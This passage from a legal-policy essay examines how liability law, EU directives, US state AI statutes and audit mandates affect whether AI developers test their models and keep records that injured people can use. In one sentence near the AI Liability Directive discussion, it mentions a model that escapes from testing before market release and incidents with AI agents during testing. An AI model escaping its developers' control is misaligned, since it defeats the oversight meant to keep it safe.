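The main objection to all these shields is that they deprive people who have already been harmed of their best evidence. The court made this point about discrimination in *University of Pennsylvania*, and the objection is stronger for AI because outsiders can rarely show what a developer knew before it released a model.

Protecting opinions but not facts answers much of the objection. The family could still use the six transcripts, their date and the names of the people who received them, which is nearly everything it needs to prove notice. It would lose the tester's explanation and perhaps the engineers' assessment of possible repairs, which might have proved that a safer design was available. The rule might also protect a spreadsheet weighing the cost of a delay against deaths. That could be worthwhile if jurors punish companies for making such comparisons,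 as Viscusi's experiments suggest.

But this design would do little to persuade a developer to run the test, because the jury would still see the transcripts, which the developer fears most. The protection would mainly help a developer that has already decided to test, by letting its engineers explain the results frankly.

Ending the protection when a fault goes unrepaired has the opposite weakness. It denies protection to a developer that knowingly leaves a lethal fault in place, but it barely helps one that tests before release. In the earlier worked example, the developer repairs every fault it finds. A repaired fault injures nobody, so no lawsuit arises in which the developer needs the protection, and not testing remains cheaper.

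The condition works better for a product already in use. Suppose the assistant has been on sale for a year and has caused $100 million of harm that nobody has traced to it. As before, the victims recover with a probability of 0.3 without a record of the fault and 0.7 with one. A test now would come too late to prove that the developer knew of the danger when they were hurt, so leave punitive damages aside. Finding the fault would still increase the compensation that the developer expects to pay by:

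(0.7 − 0.3) × $100 million = $40 million

A shield that applies only if the developer repairs the flaw removes this cost and protects the people who would use the assistant next year. If the developer would never have tested without the shield, last year's victims lose nothing, because the record would not otherwise exist. If the developer would have tested anyway, those victims lose $40 million in expected compensation.

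The rule for lenders reduces that loss. To keep its protection, a bank must offer a remedy to any actual applicant whom the self-test shows it probably discriminated against. It owes no remedy to testers, who were not seeking loans. An AI developer can often find the people affected more easily than a bank can, because it may still have the conversations. A similar law could require the maker of the medicines assistant to search its logs for users who received lethal dosage advice, then warn them or compensate their families, before it could withhold the test report from anyone.

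## Required records and presumptions against missing evidence

A legal shield makes a test less risky for a developer, but the developer can still decide not to run it. A legislature can take away that choice by requiring the test and a record of it. It can also tell judges to presume that a product is defective if the maker's evidence is missing, so that missing evidence hurts the maker's case about as much as a damaging document would. The European Union (EU) is introducing both methods. American legislatures have mostly required AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. American judges can punish a company for destroying evidence, but seldom for never creating it.

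### The European presumption of defect

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and its definition of a product includes software. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text had December 9, until an official correction in May 2026.)

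The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once they have sued and made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in an easily understood form. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, the maker may therefore have to compile and classify what it holds. For example, a developer might have to turn a million lines of test output into a table of failures.

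If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The claimant does not have to show that the maker meant to hide anything. In the Florida case over the missing crash snapshot, Judge Bloom refused to treat Autopilot as proven defective because she was not persuaded that Tesla had acted deliberately. Under the directive, Tesla's intentions would not have mattered, although the company could have argued that it had disclosed the data in time for the trial.

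A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

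The presumption for withheld evidence covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it does not apply when a developer has no report to withhold because it never ran the test. Other parts of the directive partly address this. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the court judges this by the state of scientific knowledge rather than by what the developer knew. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

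The directive also makes a damaging report less expensive for the developer than it would be in California. It compensates victims for their losses but provides no punitive damages, so proof that managers knew of a fault does not multiply the award. Easier proof also raises the amount a developer can expect to pay without a report. In the earlier worked example, the developer began testing once victims had more than a 40% chance of recovering damages without its records. The directive could well raise their chances above that level when the harm is easy to see.

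Legal privilege may give a developer's red-team findings less protection in Europe. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries do not treat communications with in-house counsel as privileged. To keep the findings confidential there, a developer would have to rely on outside lawyers, and its claim of privilege might still fail.

### Two medicines assistants in Munich

Suppose two companies release AI assistants that answer questions about medicines in Germany on December 10, 2026. The first company's assistant is a language model that answers users directly. In the second company's assistant, a language model drafts each answer, and a written rule checks any dose in the draft against a table of maximum doses and blocks the draft if the dose is too high. The second company's software logs every check.

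A man with liver disease asks the first assistant how much of a painkiller he can take, follows its answer and dies. His widow has the conversation on his phone, and a doctor confirms that the dose was dangerous for him. This evidence should be enough to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to produce its test reports and let her expert examine the model. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.

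If the company hands over everything, the expert can repeat the conversation but probably can't explain why the model chose that dose. The widow may not need that explanation, because a court could find that people are entitled to expect a medicines assistant not to give lethal advice, and it must presume the causal link if the death is of a kind that typically results from the defect. If there is real doubt about the defect or the causal link, she can argue that the model's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company would then have to rebut the presumption. Its best evidence would be careful tests of how the assistant answers people with liver disease, and without them it would have little to offer.

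Now suppose the man used the second assistant. The log shows that the rule compared the dose with the limit for healthy adults because the table had no entry for liver disease. His widow can prove the defect from one line of the log, without relying on a presumption. But if the log shows that the assistant gave a safe dose and the man doubled it, the company can defend itself just as easily. The maker of the opaque assistant also has a record of the conversation, but may have trouble showing that the model would not have given worse advice on another day.

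An inspectable design is therefore a better choice for a company in Europe than in the US, where the injured family normally bears the cost of making sense of an opaque model. The advantage is smaller for slow harms. Suppose a woman becomes depressed after using a companion chatbot for a year. She can easily show that the model is complicated, but she also has to show that a defect is likely, and her history is weak evidence of one. If the developer never studied its users, neither the presumption for withheld evidence nor the one for complexity would necessarily help her.

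No court has yet applied the new rules. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide in their first judgments when a software fault justifies compensation.

The directive also leaves out many people and companies that AI may harm. A rejected job applicant cannot use it to claim for discrimination, and a business cannot use it to claim for its own losses. It generally would not cover a model that escapes from a test before it goes on the market. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people suing over a developer's fault to obtain evidence about high-risk AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have revived the debate. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability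 rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing the rules back.

### Which countries are ready

An EU directive requires governments to pass their own laws, and an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a company. The deadline for this one is December 9, 2026. By August, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other countries had published drafts. The firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

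Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that day. The government published it on October 27 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Januschewsky, an Austrian software maker, found that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, but it would take effect on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*).

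If the man with liver disease had lived in Vienna, his widow might therefore have to sue under Austria's 1988 law. Austrian judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. If the wording doesn't allow it, she could try to recover her loss from the Austrian state. Even among countries that meet the deadline, the law may differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden drafted a less demanding version of the excessive-difficulties test, and that a court may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

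The starting date also raises a question about AI services that companies keep updating. A new model released on December 10 is covered. But a company that opened its chat service in 2023 and makes a small change in 2027 will probably argue that the service is still the old product and so is not covered.

### What AI laws require developers to write down

The presumption for withheld evidence is more useful if another law already requires the record. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires records for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. In the US, California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

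| Source of the duty | What the developer must produce | Who sees it | Whether a private plaintiff can get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk analysis, test reports, automatic logs, reports of serious incidents | National authorities, which must protect confidential information | Not under the act itself, but a court can order the developer to disclose its own copy |
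| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluations, adversarial tests, reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The same |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | The public sees the framework and some summaries; the state's emergency office sees incident reports | Yes for what is public; the company's copy of the rest through discovery |
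| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework and incident reports | The public sees the framework; a state office sees incident reports | The same as in California |
| White House accord | Work with an outside auditor | Not yet settled | Probably through discovery from the company |

The AI Act requires developers to record much of what a cautious lawyer would advise them not to write down. The technical file for a high-risk system must state what the system is designed to optimise, explain the main design choices and trade-offs, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The developer must keep this file for ten years. It must also look for foreseeable risks and test the system. If somebody dies, the developer must normally report the incident within ten days of learning of it.

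These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A medicines assistant sold to guide treatment would probably count as a medical device. If its maker offers it only as a source of general information, the high-risk rules may not apply.

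The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires them to record who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, as the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. This record would show a plaintiff seeking punitive damages in California whom to question.

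The two European laws reinforce each other when both apply. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the recitals, this includes a product without legally required logging equipment. From December 2027, the maker of a high-risk system that leaves out the logs will therefore risk both a fine and a presumption of defect in court.

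SB 53 is much narrower. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that trains a capable model with less computation may fall outside them. The law mainly concerns catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Deaths caused by an assistant giving lethal advice to one user at a time would not meet that definition, regardless of the total. A company must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

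Members of the public cannot use California's public records law to get the incident reports. But that restriction applies to the state's copy, and SB 53 creates no general privilege for the company's copy. Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking the reporting rules. An injured family would have to sue under ordinary product liability or negligence law and request the reports in discovery.

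New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required them to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought the act closer to SB 53, and the final version seems to have dropped this requirement. That is a loss for plaintiffs, because the records would have shown what testing a company actually did, rather than just the plans described in its published framework.

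The auditors in the White House accord come from voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, rather than from a statute. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards are set.

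An auditor's report in a company's files would be open to discovery like other business documents. The company could claim privilege if its lawyers hired the auditor, but the claim would be weak if the company had already promised the government an audit. A plaintiff could also subpoena the auditor, though with less chance of success. The accord does not give injured people any right to see the findings.

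### Crash recorders spread without a mandate

Cars offer the best evidence that companies will keep records plaintiffs can use. A crash recorder is a small memory, usually in the computer that controls the airbags. It stores a few seconds of data about speed, braking, the accelerator and seat belts, and keeps overwriting the old data with new data until a crash triggers a save.

In 2006 NHTSA set standards for the event data recorders that carmakers chose to install and required those companies to ensure that a tool for reading them was commercially available. It proposed in 2012 to require a recorder in every new car and light truck, but withdrew the proposal in February 2019 as unnecessary because 99.6% of model-year 2017 light vehicles already had one. By then courts had been accepting the data as evidence for years. Under a 2015 federal statute, the data belongs to the car's owner or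 lessee, but a court can still order its disclosure.

Carmakers had good reasons to install recorders despite the legal risk. They wanted to know how their airbags performed in real crashes, and adding memory to the existing airbag computer was cheap. The data also often help the carmaker. In Bachman v. General Motors, an Illinois case decided on appeal in 2002, a driver said that her airbag had gone off before the crash and caused it. GM used the recorder data to argue that the crash had set off the airbag, and won. When NHTSA examined recorders from 58 Toyotas that drivers said had accelerated by themselves, it found no sign of braking in 35.

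The spread of crash recorders gives good reason to expect that AI developers will keep logs, but little reason to expect that they will run embarrassing tests. A stored conversation resembles a crash recorder because it shows what happened to one person and often clears the company, whereas a red-team report shows what the company knew before anyone was hurt. The spread of recorders also does not show that a mandate works, because the US never imposed one.

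The EU has required an event data recorder in every new car sold there since July 2024. But its rules reserve the data for accident research by public authorities and bar the recorder from identifying the individual car or its owner. An injured person in Munich may therefore get less evidence from a mandatory recorder than someone in Texas gets from one the manufacturer chose to install.

### New York City's missing hiring audits

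New York City's experience with a compulsory AI audit is much less encouraging. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias each year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial group and sex:

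impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city does not require an employer to fix a low ratio, but publishing one could lead to a lawsuit.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

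The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions and publish nothing, and an outsider cannot tell it apart from one that uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the published audits showed high ratios because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results did not publish theirs.

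City officials did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones have little effect if violations go undetected.

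A presumption might have changed the employers' calculation. If an employer with no audit had to prove in a discrimination suit that its tool was fair, skipping the audit would create a legal risk even without an inspector. But the applicant would first have to discover that the employer used a tool, which is hard without a notice. A public register of tools would help applicants discover this more than a better audit would.

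### Records that satisfy the rule and miss the fault

An accurate audit can also leave out what matters. Local Law 144 requires ratios for race and sex but not for age or disability. The plaintiffs suing Workday allege both age and disability discrimination, so a compliant audit could fail to address much of their case. If a law specifies exactly what to measure, a developer may measure nothing else. Under a vaguer law, such as SB 53, the company writes its own framework and can choose tests that it expects to pass.

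Duties to report incidents have a different weakness. The deadlines in the EU, California and New York generally start when the company learns of an incident or concludes that one has happened, so a developer that never checks whether its users come to harm may never have anything to report. GM faced the same kind of rule, and its employees had learned to avoid the word "defect". A reporting rule works much better alongside a duty to look for harm, such as a requirement to run a minimum number of test conversations for each serious danger.

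Developers may also delete logs before anyone needs them. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and the responsible company. A family that finds a conversation on a dead man's phone nine months later may learn that the company has lawfully deleted its logs, which would make it difficult to argue that the company was withholding evidence.

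Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. A European judge can limit who sees confidential evidence, as American judges did with Toyota's source code. SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets from what it publishes but requires it to keep the full version for five years. Secrecy does more harm to people outside the lawsuit. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and Tesla has routinely had the descriptions of its crashes removed from the public data as confidential business information. A victim's lawyer may get a description in discovery, but other drivers can't see it and use it to avoid the same danger.

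Recordkeeping is hard to reconcile with privacy. People tell chat assistants about illnesses, affairs and thoughts of suicide, and a company that keeps every conversation for years holds records that hackers could steal and lawyers could demand. A developer could save only the conversations that set off a safety alarm, much as a car's crash recorder saves data only around a crash. But it would then lose the cases the alarm missed, which engineers most need to study.

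It could add a random sample. If it saved 1% of all conversations and a fault had occurred in 600 of them, the chance that the sample contained at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^600 ≈ 99.8%

A 1% sample of conversations would be enough to discover the fault, but each victim's family would have only a 1% chance of finding the victim's conversation in it. The developer could solve this by giving every user a digitally signed copy and keeping only a short code that proves the copy is genuine. The family would then hold the evidence, and the developer would have far fewer private conversations to protect.
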